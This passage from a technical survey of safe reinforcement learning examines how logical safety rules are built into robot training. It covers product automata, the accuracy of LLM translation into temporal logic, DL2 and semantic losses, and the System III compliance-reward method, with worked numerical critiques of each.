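The countdown is a problem for the agent because its policy chooses an action from the present state alone. Suppose the submarine has one diver on board and is 12 steps below the surface, with another diver 10 steps away at the same depth. Fetching that diver and then surfacing takes 22 steps. The submarine has time to do this with 28 steps left, but with 15 left it has to go up now. The screen can look the same in both cases, so a policy whose only input is the screen can't choose correctly in both.

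The solution is to give the agent the automaton's state as well. If s is the state of the game and q is the state of the automaton, the enlarged state is the pair (s, q). The action moves the game from s to s′ with the usual probability, and the labels of s′ determine the automaton's next state:

$$P^{\otimes}\big((s,q),a,(s',q')\big) = \begin{cases} P(s,a,s') & \text{if } q' = \Delta(q, L(s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

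Here L is the labelling function and Δ is the automaton's table of moves. The result is again a Markov decision process, called the *product*. In the product, a rule about a sequence becomes a rule about a single state. The agent must never enter a pair whose automaton state is "violated". Designers can then apply the rule through a cost signal, a reward or a shield, as they would a minimum-distance rule.

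Pairing each state with an automaton state makes the problem bigger. If the robot on the 20 by 20 grid had a rule with 32 automaton states, its 400 cells would become 12,800 pairs, although it could not reach all of them. Agents that learn from images can sometimes avoid building the product. For Seaquest, Goodall and Belardinelli use a network with a memory of earlier steps, which has to learn to keep track of the deadline. Their program still runs the automaton to determine when the agent has broken the rule.

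### How well people read and write formulas

One advantage of a formula is that other people can check it, at least in principle. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether they can. They showed 62 people a simulated game of capture the flag and a rule in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for measured quantities. Participants had to say whether every plan that obeyed the rule would keep the robots safe and win the game. If not, they had to say whether no plan could obey the rule or whether some plans that obeyed it could lose.

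People judged the rules correctly 45% of the time on average. Half of the rules were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. People tended to accept rules whether or not they were valid, and were usually wrong about rules that allowed the robots to lose. They were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in the right ones. Familiarity with formal logic helped somewhat, but showing the rule as English text or as a decision tree made no significant difference.

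Writing formulas appears to be harder than reading them. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) found that translating English into LTL was the most common source of errors, and that researchers in formal methods and robotics made mistakes similar to learners'. Both results are good reasons to test a formula on sample states. The person checking a state only needs to know whether it is safe, because a program can evaluate the formula.

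### Rules translated by language models

Language models can translate safety instructions from English. Zhan and colleagues gave several models safety rules for household tasks, together with a description of the objects and possible actions, and compared the resulting formulas with reference versions. A translation counted as correct if it was logically equivalent to the reference, even if it looked different. To check this, a program searches for a sequence of states that satisfies one formula but not the other. These percentages are from a revised version of the paper, which includes models from 2026:

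| Model | Syntax error | Wrong meaning | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.0 | 15.6 | 84.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1 | 17.8 | 82.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0 | 23.4 | 76.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 28.4 | 71.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.0 | 32.1 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.6 | 70.7 | 29.1 |

The best model got roughly one rule in six wrong, and the newer models in the table did no better than the older ones. Two smaller models, from Mistral and Meta, produced almost no correct formulas.

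A syntax error does little harm because the program that reads the formula will reject it, but a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning can be used in training without being caught. Better syntax does not solve this problem. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 93.7% of the formulas were well-formed but only 27.8% had the intended meaning, although the test was hard, and GPT-4o scored 8.3% on it without examples. *LTLGuard* (2026) raised the proportion of valid formulas produced by a small model, Mistral-7B, from 10% to 92.8%, but only 38.5% were correct.

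Longer rules are harder to translate. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, generated 1,475 formulas and described each in English in four ways. Without examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 translated 68% correctly and GPT-5.5 63%, and accuracy fell as the formulas grew larger and had more nested operators. These scores may understate the models' accuracy on typical safety rules, since a random formula with up to ten different predicates is more convoluted than most things people say to a robot. Some of the English descriptions were also faulty. Bayat and colleagues checked those that no model had translated correctly and rewrote 29% of all the descriptions, which raised the average score by about nine percentage points.

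Asking the model again helps with some rules but not others. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tested six models on 15 requirements, with five attempts at each. The success rate on a single attempt ranged from 17% to 100%, depending on the requirement. For 12 of the 15, every model produced at least one correct formula in five attempts. For the hardest requirement, only two of the six models did. Even when one of the five formulas is correct, someone has to recognise which one it is.

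Most of these systems therefore need a person to check the result. In *T3 Planner* (2025), a system for planning robot movements, people familiar with formal methods check the syntax and meaning of each formula. Bayat and colleagues instead use fixed grammatical rules to convert the formula back into English, then ask the user to confirm the English version. This should catch a formula that differs from what the user said, but it is less likely to catch an instruction with consequences the user hasn't thought of, given how little the English versions helped Siu and colleagues' participants.

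Restricting what the model can write is another way to reduce errors. In Feng and colleagues' system, GPT-4o fills in a template with the type of rule, the object, the distance to keep and the maximum speeds, instead of writing free-form logic. In 60 attempts at translating 12 instructions, it produced 52 correct rules and asked for clarification in the other eight. This is much better than the LTL results, although the test was small and the template can't express a rule such as the Seaquest deadline.

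### Predicates learned from images

A distance is easy to calculate from coordinates, but nobody has a formula for determining from pixels whether a robot is pointing a knife at a person. In *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) have experts write the rules and train a network to judge whether the predicates are true. They argue that the responsible institution should decide what counts as safe.

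A rule might state that a scene is unsafe if the robot is holding scissors and the scissors are close to a person. The network gives each of these two predicates a value between 0 and 1, and the program multiplies the values to get the truth value of the whole condition. Because this calculation is differentiable, the network can learn the individual predicates from labels for the whole rule, so people don't have to label every predicate in every image.

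In tests on photographs of real robots, the system judged 92% of scenes correctly across all tasks. Two vision-language models (which take both images and text) reached 55% at most, even with the rules in their prompts, but both were small (9 and 4 billion parameters). The system could also handle exceptions that depend on the object, such as treating a cup held above a laptop as unsafe but a towel held there as safe.

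Multiplying the values can cause the system to miss a hazard when the network's predictions are uncertain. If the network assigns 0.7 to "holding scissors" and 0.7 to "close to a person", the product is 0.49. A program with a threshold of 0.5 would classify the scene as safe, although the network rates each predicate as more likely true than false. The system also evaluates each image separately, so it can't yet apply rules about the order of events or about where a moving object is heading.

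### Finding faults in a rule

A tester who checks only dangerous states can miss a reversed inequality. The reversed grid rule requires the robot to be within lb of *every* unsafe cell. If the unsafe cells are far enough apart, no position satisfies this, so the formula is false everywhere. That result is correct for unsafe cells, so the tester finds the mistake only by checking a safe cell, where the formula should be true.

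Contradictory clauses also make a formula false everywhere. Barez and colleagues' rule for the Button task requires the robot to stay between a minimum and a maximum distance from every hazard. Suppose the maximum is 3 and two hazards are 7 apart. No position is within 3 of both, so the robot breaks the rule wherever it goes. A reward for obeying the rule would be zero on every step, so the robot would learn nothing from it, and a strict shield would have to block every action.

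A solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, can detect such a contradiction before training. But it has to check more than one layout, because Safety Gym draws a new one for each episode and the same rule can be satisfied when the hazards are 5 apart. A solver also wouldn't flag the maximum distance as a mistake, even though it counts a robot as unsafe for being too far from a hazard.

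A hazard missing from the rule is harder to find, because the rule's author will probably leave it out of the test states too. Finding it requires a count of accidents that doesn't depend on the rule. In Safety Gym, the omission shows up as a cost that keeps rising even though the agent satisfies φ on every step. A real robot has no such cost signal unless someone records collisions and damage separately.

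A correct formula can still give the wrong answer if a sensor supplies the wrong values. "For all" is especially vulnerable because it covers only the objects on the program's list. If the camera misses an object, the rule doesn't apply to it. If the list is empty, the formula is true everywhere, so a robot with a covered lens would pass every check. One precaution is to add a predicate that is true only when the sensors are working, and to count any area they can't see as unsafe.

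Feng and colleagues list ambiguous instructions, drift in the robot's estimate of its position, and missed objects among the causes of failure in their system. The program can also make the opposite error and draw an object too large, which blocks the robot's path. In ten simulated runs with instructions that stated only a general concern, such as the risk of fruit falling from the trees, the robot never broke the rule but reached its goal only six times. Overcautious perception stopped it in two of the other runs. In a simulator, a researcher can separate sensor errors from errors in the formula by evaluating φ twice at each step, once with the true positions and once with the sensed ones.

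## Adding the rule to the training loss

Once a formula has passed its tests, a designer can build it into the training loss. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, calculates how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. But a formula is either true or false, and a small change in the parameters usually doesn't change which. If a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a wall, for example, the rule is as false at 0.2 metres as at 0.4, so the truth value doesn't indicate which way to move the parameters. The designer therefore replaces it with a graded number, the *rule loss*, which serves as the regulariser.

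Training then minimises a total:

$$L_{\text{total}}(\theta) = L_{\text{policy}}(\theta) + w\,L_{\text{rule}}(\theta) .$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, and the policy loss is the part that falls as the expected return rises. The weight w sets how much the rule counts, and choosing it is a problem of its own. Because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, each training step is

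$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\big(\nabla L_{\text{policy}} + w\,\nabla L_{\text{rule}}\big),$$

where η is the size of the step. The step changes only the parameters, so the rule loss has an effect only if it depends on something the network outputs. The robot's present distance from the wall does not, because the robot is already there. The distance after its next move does. Suppose the robot is 0.7 metres from the wall and the policy outputs a move of 0.5 metres towards it. The predicted distance is 0.2 metres, and a shorter move would increase it. A rule about distances therefore needs a forward model, a function that predicts the next state, before it can train a policy in this way.

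### DL2 measures how far a rule is from true

Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, give a translation for comparisons and for the words that join them. The score for "x is at most y" is the amount by which x exceeds y, or zero if it doesn't:

$$L(x \le y) = \max(x - y,\ 0) .$$

If the required distance is 0.5 metres and the predicted distance is 0.2 metres, the score is 0.3. Each centimetre taken off the move lowers the score by 0.01, and the score reaches zero when the move is 0.2 metres long.

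The program adds the two scores for "A and B" and multiplies them for "A or B". It removes negations before scoring by rewriting the formula, so "not (x ≤ y)" becomes "y < x". Since no score is negative, a sum is zero only if both parts are zero, and a product is zero if either part is. Fischer and colleagues conclude that the loss is zero exactly when the formula is true.

The repaired rule for a robot that has to work close to objects shows how the parts combine. It requires a distance of at least 0.1, and either a distance of at least 0.5 or a speed of at most 0.2. At a distance of 0.3 and a speed of 1, the score is

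$$0 + (0.5 - 0.3)\times(1 - 0.2) = 0.16 .$$

An extra 0.01 of distance lowers this by 0.008, while 0.01 less speed lowers it by 0.002, so training will mostly push the robot away from the object rather than slow it down. That is reasonable for an "or" rule, since the distance is nearer to its threshold than the speed is.

Adding scores is harder because the parts may have different units. Suppose a rule requires both a minimum distance and a low speed. Measuring distance in centimetres instead of metres turns a shortfall of 0.3 into 30 but leaves the speed score unchanged, so distance now dominates the training. Fischer and colleagues note that, with their own losses, gradient methods tend to work on one term and neglect the other when the two differ greatly in size.

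The experiments covered image classification and other prediction tasks, not robots. One rule required that a picture of a car, even when slightly altered, score higher for "truck" than for "dog". Compliance rose from 50% to 99%, while accuracy fell from 92% to 89%. Compliance with a harder rule, about images that blend two handwritten digits, rose only from 18% to 42%. Each pass through the data took roughly twice as long when the rule concerned only the training examples, and about ten times as long when the program also searched for counterexamples near them.

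### Semantic loss measures the probability of obeying

*A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) uses the network's probabilities to calculate how likely the output is to satisfy the formula. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of that probability.

This suits a policy that gives a probability to each action. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, use a related loss inside a shield, and write the probability of a safe action in state s as

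$$P_\pi(\text{safe} \mid s) = \sum_a P(\text{safe} \mid s, a)\,\pi(a \mid s) .$$

Suppose the policy gives four actions the probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the rule permits the first and third. The probability of a safe action is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and the loss is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. If training raises that probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11.

A network of this kind usually computes a score for each action and converts the scores to probabilities. In the example, a gradient step of size 1 taken directly on the scores would change them by +0.27, −0.30, +0.13 and −0.10, raising the probability of a safe action from 0.6 to 0.71. The agent does not have to try any of the actions first. This loss also treats the two safe actions alike, so the policy loss still determines which of them the agent favours.

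In the slippery grid, no action on the one-cell-wide bridge is certain to be safe. Going forwards, going back and staying put each have a 0.94 chance of avoiding the unsafe cells. Moving to either side has only a 0.09 chance, because it usually takes the robot off the bridge. A policy that picks among the five actions at random is safe with probability (3 × 0.94 + 2 × 0.09)/5 = 0.6, so its loss is again 0.51. The lowest loss that training can reach is −ln 0.94, or 0.06. If training applies the loss separately to each state the robot visits, it teaches the robot not to step off the bridge but does not directly teach it to avoid the bridge.

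### Weighted model counting

With four actions, the probability of satisfying the rule is a short sum. Many networks instead have a set of yes-or-no outputs, and a formula may link all of them. Xu and colleagues treat each output as an independent event with its own probability. Computing the probability that the formula is true then means listing every combination of yes and no that satisfies it, multiplying the probabilities within each combination, and adding the products. This is called *weighted model counting*, where a "model" is a combination that makes the formula true.

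If the four numbers above belonged to independent outputs, the network could switch on two actions at once, or none. There would be 16 combinations, and the formula "exactly one output is on, and it is the first or the third" would be true in two of them. Their weights are

$$0.4 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.202 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.6 \times 0.7 \times 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.076 .$$

The total is 0.277, which gives a loss of 1.28 instead of 0.51. The simple sum is the right calculation for a policy because a policy always picks exactly one action. Using the original paper's formula unchanged would mean training on the wrong loss.

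Forty yes-or-no outputs have about 1.1 trillion combinations, too many to list at every training step. Xu and colleagues therefore compile the formula into a *circuit*, a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions that gives the same total. Replacing every "and" with a multiplication and every "or" with an addition works only if the alternatives never overlap, so the compiler has to rewrite the formula to separate them. For example, if A and B each have probability 0.6, adding them for "A or B" gives 1.2, which isn't a probability. Rewriting the rule as "A, or else B without A" gives 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84.

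Compilation happens once. After that, the time needed to compute the loss and its gradient is proportional to the size of the circuit. For the rule "exactly one of n outputs is on", the time per step is proportional to n, but other rules produce much larger circuits. In a game with moving hazards, Yang and colleagues compiled safety rules covering one to four steps ahead. Between the one-step and four-step rules, the number of sensor readings rose from 4 to 40, the circuit size from 116 to 373,676, and the evaluation time from 0.01 to 27 seconds. They give no return or violation figures for the four-step rule.

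DL2 avoids this extra computation because its loss is only as long as the formula. So does *fuzzy logic*, which gives each statement a truth value between 0 and 1 and combines the values by arithmetic. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) compares fuzzy and probabilistic scoring and finds that fuzzy scoring generally takes less computation, since it needs no compilation.

### Gradients that vanish

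A translation that is quick to compute can still fail to train anything. One common fuzzy-logic version of "and" adds the two truth values, subtracts 1, and counts anything below zero as zero. Fischer and colleagues give the example of two values that should both be 1 but start at 0.2. Their sum is 0.4, so the combined value is zero and stays zero if either value rises slightly, which leaves training with no gradient to follow. DL2 instead adds each value's distance from 1. The loss is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, and it falls as either value rises toward 1.

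*DeepLog* reports that a vanishing gradient does less harm in a loss than elsewhere, because the network also learns directly from labelled data. In reinforcement learning, the policy loss would have to provide that other learning signal, but it may provide little early in training, when the agent has seldom found any reward.

DL2 also has a flat region, but on the other side, where the network already meets the rule and the gradient is zero. Suppose the rule for the four actions caps the total probability of the unsafe ones at 0.1. DL2 gives the starting policy a loss of 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 and stops lowering the total once it reaches 0.1. Semantic loss is still 0.105 at that point and keeps falling as the probability of a safe action approaches 1. A designer who uses DL2 should therefore set a threshold stricter than the limit the policy must meet.

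In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) give evidence that this flat region matters. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits under the rule that the score for the correct digit must stay above a threshold, even if someone alters the image slightly. For the network trained with DL2, a program that searched for violations found none on any test image. But a verifier, which checks every possible alteration within the allowed range, could prove the rule for only 24% of the images it examined. It found a violation for 47% and ran out of time on the other 29%. With two logics whose gradient continues after the rule is met, it proved the rule for 93%. The rule was a single comparison, so the treatment of "and" and "or" can't explain the gap. Flinkow and colleagues suspect that the lost gradient and the range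 of values the loss can take both contribute. Their networks were small, but a rule loss of zero on every state in training is weak evidence that the rule holds in the states in between.

### Equivalent formulas with different scores

DL2 can give different scores to rules that mean the same thing. At a distance of 0.2 metres, "keep 0.5 metres away" scores 0.3. Joining two copies of that rule with "and" raises the score to 0.6, while joining them with "or" lowers it to 0.09. A long formula can easily repeat a requirement by accident in different words. All three versions score zero in exactly the same states, so the wording doesn't change what counts as safe, but it does change how strongly training pushes towards safety, much as changing w would.

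Combining the scores differently can't remove the problem entirely. Flinkow and colleagues cite a theorem by Varnai and Dimarogonas that no way of combining two scores can be unaffected by repetition, be unaffected by grouping, and also respond to an improvement in either part. DL2 adds the scores, so repetition affects the result. Taking the worse of the two scores would avoid this, but training would then ignore the other part until it became the worse one.

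Semantic loss gives equivalent formulas the same score because it depends only on which outputs satisfy the whole formula, not on scores for its parts. Xu and colleagues tried two reasonable fuzzy versions of the rule that an image belongs to exactly one class. One always equaled 1 and the other stayed within 0.01 of 1, so the network learned nothing from either.

For a policy with a handful of actions, semantic loss seems the better choice, since the sum takes little compute and the result doesn't depend on how the rule is worded. DL2 is a more natural fit for continuous actions, such as a speed or a steering angle, because there is no short list of probabilities to add.

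### Temporal rules in sequence models

Both translations score one output at a time. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Ansarifard, Mancanelli et al., 2026) applies a rule loss to whole episodes. It uses linear temporal logic over *finite* traces, in which every sequence has a last step. So if an episode ends with the stove on, the agent has broken the rule that someone must eventually turn it off.

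Their policies are transformers, the type of network behind language models. Such a network learns from recorded episodes to predict the next item in a sequence of states, actions and rewards. The method has four steps:

1. A program converts the formula into a finite automaton.
2. The network generates sample episodes. At each step it passes on a set of probabilities that comes close to a definite choice, because a definite choice would have no gradient.
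3. The automaton processes these probabilities. It keeps a probability for each of its states instead of being in just one.
4. The rule loss is minus the logarithm of the average probability that an episode satisfies the formula.

If each step of a five-step episode has a 0.1 chance of hitting a bomb, the chance of reaching the end safely is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, and the rule loss is 0.53. The total loss is α times the rule loss plus (1 − α) times the ordinary prediction loss.

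Ansarifard and colleagues tested the method on a small grid with walls, bombs and goals. One rule was to avoid bombs, and the other was to avoid bombs and reach a goal. They applied both rules to a Decision Transformer, which produces actions to match a requested return, and a Trajectory Transformer, which models the whole episode. The table gives results for the plain network (α = 0) and the best setting, averaged over three runs.

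| Network and rule | α | Obeyed rule | Reached goal | Hit bomb | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision, either rule | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | −1.46 |
| Decision, either rule | 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 0% | −0.78 |
| Trajectory, avoid bombs | 0 | 35.3% | 1.8% | 64.7% | −0.93 |
| Trajectory, avoid bombs | 0.8 | 49.9% | 2.7% | 47.0% | −0.79 |
| Trajectory, avoid bombs and reach goal | 0 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 64.7% | −0.93 |
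| Trajectory, avoid bombs and reach goal | 0.1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 65.0% | −0.90 |

The Decision Transformer's large improvement depended heavily on α. The rule had no effect at values up to 0.4. At 0.6 the agent avoided every bomb but never reached a goal, and it did both only at 0.8. One likely reason for these jumps is that the agent always took its most probable move during testing. If the rule loss cuts the probability of a fatal move from 0.9 to 0.6, the agent still makes that move because it remains the most probable. The Trajectory Transformer improved much less and still hit a bomb in about two thirds of episodes under the combined rule. Ansarifard and colleagues have no explanation for the difference.

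These agents also did not explore. They learned from a fixed set of recordings, so training could not cause an accident, and any harm had already happened during data collection. The experiment is evidence that a temporal rule can improve a finished policy, but it has no measure of safety during training like Safety Gym's cost rate.

### Why unsafe actions remain possible

In an agent that does explore, the rule loss competes with the reward. Take a single choice between a safe action and an unsafe one that earns R more reward, and let p be the probability of the unsafe one. Apart from a constant, the total loss is

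$$-Rp - w\ln(1-p) .$$

Setting the derivative of the total loss to zero gives 1 − p = w/R. With R = 1 and w = 0.5, the policy that minimises the loss takes the unsafe action half the time, and further training won't change that. If w is at least as large as R, the best value of p is zero, though the network will only approach zero.

Small probabilities of unsafe actions add up over an episode. If the agent acts safely with probability 0.999 at every step, an episode of 1,000 steps contains one unsafe action on average, and about 63% of episodes contain at least one. An average of one is well within Safety Gym's limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode if each unsafe action causes one unsafe step, but it could be far too many for a robot arm next to a person.

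Supervised experiments show the same pattern of large gains and remaining violations. Xu and colleagues trained a network to predict shortest paths on a grid, and semantic loss raised the share of outputs that were valid paths from 7% to 70%. On a task of ranking types of sushi, it raised the share of valid rankings from 3% to 55%. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) finds that semantic loss "only encourages consistency during training". On the paper's hardest tasks, consistency with the formula was between 0.21 and 0.42, where 1 is perfect. A layer that builds the formula into the prediction satisfies the formula every time.

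The risk is greatest at the start of training, unless the designer trains the policy on the rule beforehand. Yang and colleagues found that, with perfect sensors, combining the loss with a shield led to 24.7% fewer violations over all of training than using the loss alone.

### The objection in System III

Barez and colleagues argue for leaving the rule out of the loss. They say regularisers rely on large sets of samples and may need heavy engineering for each domain. They object to semantic loss because model counting relies on SAT solvers, which can also find contradictions in a rule. They also consider such methods unsuitable where the agent must obey the constraints while learning.

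The complaint about samples is doubtful. A rule loss needs states on which to evaluate the formula, but those states don't have to be labelled or include failures. Fischer and colleagues trained a network to predict distances in a graph from logical rules alone, and its squared error was 0.103, against 0.090 for a network trained on the correct answers. With only 100 labelled digits, semantic loss raised Xu and colleagues' accuracy from 78% to 98%. These results make it plausible that a designer could train a policy on the rule before the policy takes any actions, but neither task involved an agent that acts, so they don't show how many samples a robot would need.

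The solver matters only for complicated formulas. The four-action rule takes one addition to compute, DL2 does no model counting, and a compiled circuit needs no search during training. A rule about distances needs a forward model before it can be added to the loss, but System III needs one too.

The objection is right about obedience during learning. It applies equally to the alternative that Barez and colleagues propose, which adds a reward when the predicted next state satisfies the rule. That reward may well be slower to prevent accidents. As soon as the network trains on a state on the bridge, semantic loss lowers the probability of both sideways moves, even if the robot has never tried them. A reward for compliance gives direct information only about the action the robot chose, so the robot may have to step off the bridge to learn that doing so earns less.

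## Rewarding actions whose predicted result obeys the rule

System III puts the rule in the reward instead of the loss. The agent keeps its ordinary training algorithm and earns a bonus of 1 whenever a learned model predicts that its action will lead to a state that obeys the rule. Barez and colleagues presented the method at a NeurIPS workshop on machine learning safety in 2022. The name refers to psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System I), which corresponds to the neural network, and slow, analytical thinking (System II), which corresponds to the logical formula.

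### One step of training

At each time step t, the program does the following:

1. The policy receives the state $s_t$ and draws an action $a_t$ from its probabilities.
2. The forward model, a second neural network, takes the state and the action and predicts the next state, $\hat s_{t+1}$.
3. The program evaluates φ on the predicted state. The compliance reward $r^c_t$ is 1 if φ is true there and 0 if it is false.
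4. The program adds this to the task reward $r^e_t$, so the total is $r_t = r^e_t + r^c_t$.

The robot carries out the action whether φ is true or false. Its real next state, $s_{t+1}$, then serves to train the forward model, whose loss is the squared difference between prediction and outcome:

$$L_F = \sum_t \lVert f(s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1} \rVert^2 .$$

Barez and colleagues train the policy with the A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) algorithm, in which another network estimates the expected return from each state. Training makes actions more likely if they did better than this estimate and less likely if they did worse.

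Suppose the agent is on the slippery, one-cell-wide bridge, the rule requires a distance of at least 0.9 cells from every unsafe cell, and the forward model predicts that every move succeeds. Going forwards, going back and staying put each earn 1, while the two sideways moves earn 0. A policy that picks the five actions equally often earns 0.6 on average. If we ignore what happens later, a forward move earns 0.4 more than average and a sideways move earns 0.6 less, so training makes sideways moves rarer.

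But nothing stops the robot from stepping sideways in the meantime. When it does, it usually lands in an unsafe cell and loses only a bonus. Barez and colleagues believe that some actions "become prohibited" because their probability falls so low. As with a rule in the loss, though, an action that is unlikely at each step still causes accidents over thousands of steps.

They also write that the agent's reward depends on how fully it satisfies the constraints, but their definition is all or nothing. A robot 0.1 cells from a hazard and one 0.8 cells away both get zero, so the agent can't learn from the reward that the second robot is closer to obeying the rule.

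### What the prediction adds

By the time the program trains the policy on a step, the robot has moved and the program has recorded its real next state, which it also uses to train the forward model. The program could therefore evaluate φ on the real state and get the same kind of reward with no prediction error. A prediction is useful for actions the robot has not taken, but System III only predicts the result of the action it has chosen.

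On a slippery floor, rewarding the predicted state can work worse than rewarding the state the robot actually reaches. A network trained on squared error learns to predict the average outcome. Slips in opposite directions cancel out, so the predicted result of a forward move is a point 0.85 cells ahead, in the middle of the bridge. Since φ is true there, the robot gets its bonus every time, even on the 6% of moves that put it in an unsafe cell. If the bonus were based on real states, it would average 0.94 for a forward move, which would reflect at least some of the bridge's risk. Barez and colleagues describe the forward model as giving a distribution over next states, and samples from an accurate distribution would include the slips, but training on squared error alone doesn't teach a network that distribution. The problem matters less where an action has almost the same result each time.

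The predictions are also least reliable at the start, when the agent has the most accidents. In the grid example, Barez and colleagues say that the model initially predicts that every move succeeds, so it doesn't account for the slips. An untrained network can be much less accurate. If it predicts the same safe spot for every action, every action earns the bonus, and the policy learns nothing about safety until the predictions improve.

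For some dangers, the model may become useful before the first accident. Safety Gym's hazards don't affect the robot's motion, so a model that has learned how the robot moves in open space can predict that a move will end inside a hazard, even if the robot has never entered one. The model can predict a collision with a pillar in much the same way, because it only has to predict that the robot will reach the pillar, not what happens when it hits.

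To benefit from this, the agent has to learn from moves it simulates but doesn't make. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) does this with a method called SMBPO (safe model-based policy optimization). An engineer specifies which states are unsafe, as in a written rule. The program starts from states the robot has visited, runs the policy for ten steps inside a learned model, and trains the policy on both the real and simulated steps. The policy can then learn from a simulated collision without the robot hitting anything.

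Thomas and colleagues report that their method had far fewer safety violations than several model-free safety methods, with comparable returns. It still begins by collecting data with a random policy, so it does not prevent the earliest accidents either.

### Looking more than one step ahead

A state can obey the rule even though an accident is already unavoidable. Thomas and colleagues call such a state *irrecoverable*, and give the example of a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but can no longer stop in time. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 metres to stop. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, the car has to start braking 10 steps before it would otherwise hit the pedestrian, but a one-step prediction covers only the next metre. System III would therefore give the full bonus on almost every step of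 the approach.

The agent can still learn to brake early, because the return includes later bonuses and the agent loses some of them if it crashes. But the one-step check gives no warning, so the agent has to learn this from approaches that ended in a crash.

Errors build up as the model predicts further ahead, because each prediction becomes the input for the next. Thomas and colleagues tried predicted runs of five and ten steps and found ten slightly better. Their method works only if the accident follows fairly soon after it becomes unavoidable, within some number of steps H*.

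They also work out how large the penalty has to be, which System III leaves open. In their analysis, an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives −C at every later step. Let the task reward on any step lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and let γ be the discount factor. An agent on its way to an accident collects at most $r_{\max}$ for H* steps and then −C for ever. A safe agent collects at least $r_{\min}$ for ever. The safe agent always does better if

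$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max} .$$

With task rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and H* = 10, C has to exceed about 0.106. This small penalty is enough because it continues forever from the moment of the accident, adding up to 10.6, and the agent also loses all the task reward it could have received afterwards.

In System III, by contrast, the agent loses a bonus of 1 for each step in which it breaks the rule, regardless of the task reward. If a shortcut has two unsafe steps and gives 5 more task reward than the safe route, the best policy takes the shortcut, even with perfect predictions.

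The guarantee behind the formula for C holds only if the same action always has the same result, the model gives a set of possible next states that always includes the real one, and the agent plans for the worst of them. Thomas and colleagues trained their agents on the average prediction instead, because planning for the worst seemed to hinder exploration, so the guarantee doesn't cover the version they tested.

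Another way to deal with an unreliable model is to allow for its errors. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds a margin for the model's uncertainty to the predicted cost, and adjusts the margin during training so that it is neither too cautious nor too lax. In the experiments, this method had fewer unsafe episodes than model-free baselines or versions of the method with parts removed. System III has no such margin, so if the rule requires 0.5 metres, a predicted distance of 0.51 metres earns the full bonus even when the model's predictions are typically wrong by 0.1 metres.

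### What λ and β control

Barez and colleagues train the policy and the forward model by minimising a single total:

$$\min_{\theta_P,\,\theta_F}\Big[-\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] + \beta L_F\Big] .$$

Here $\theta_P$ and $\theta_F$ are the parameters of the policy and the forward model. The paper prints γ without its exponent, presumably by mistake. The experiments use λ = 0.15, β = 0.3 and a learning rate of 0.001.

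According to Barez and colleagues, λ weighs the policy's loss against the importance of satisfying the constraint. As printed, it can't, because $r_t$ already contains both rewards:

$$\lambda r_t = \lambda r^e_t + \lambda r^c_t .$$

Doubling λ doubles both the task reward and the compliance reward, so the best policy stays the same. If the two networks share no parameters, λ and β only affect how fast each network learns. To make safety count for more, a designer would need to weight one of the rewards, as in $r^e_t + w\,r^c_t$.

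The description of λ is accurate for an earlier method whose objective has almost the same form. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) encourage an agent to explore by rewarding it for reaching states that its forward model failed to predict. In their objective, λ weighs the policy's loss against the losses of the networks that produce this curiosity reward. Their method also has a factor that System III lacks, η, which scales the reward and so lets a designer change how much curiosity counts relative to the task.

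The printed objective has another flaw if taken literally. It is minimised over the forward model's parameters too, and every prediction of a safe state adds 1 to the reward. Training could therefore lower the objective by making the forward model predict safe states even when those predictions are wrong. An ordinary policy-gradient update avoids this because it treats rewards as fixed numbers and changes only the policy.

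The missing weight would matter in Safety Gym. An agent that obeys the rule on every step of a 1,000-step episode earns 1,000 in compliance reward. The learning curves that Ray and colleagues published in 2019 show task returns of at most about 50. If the two rewards were added at equal weight, the task would supply at most about 5% of that agent's total.

### An incentive to stand still

A bonus for every safe step also rewards a robot for staying safe and doing nothing. Barez and colleagues don't give their discount factor, but 0.99 is a common choice and the one Thomas and colleagues use. At that value, a bonus of 1 on every step for ever is worth

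$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99} = 100 .$$

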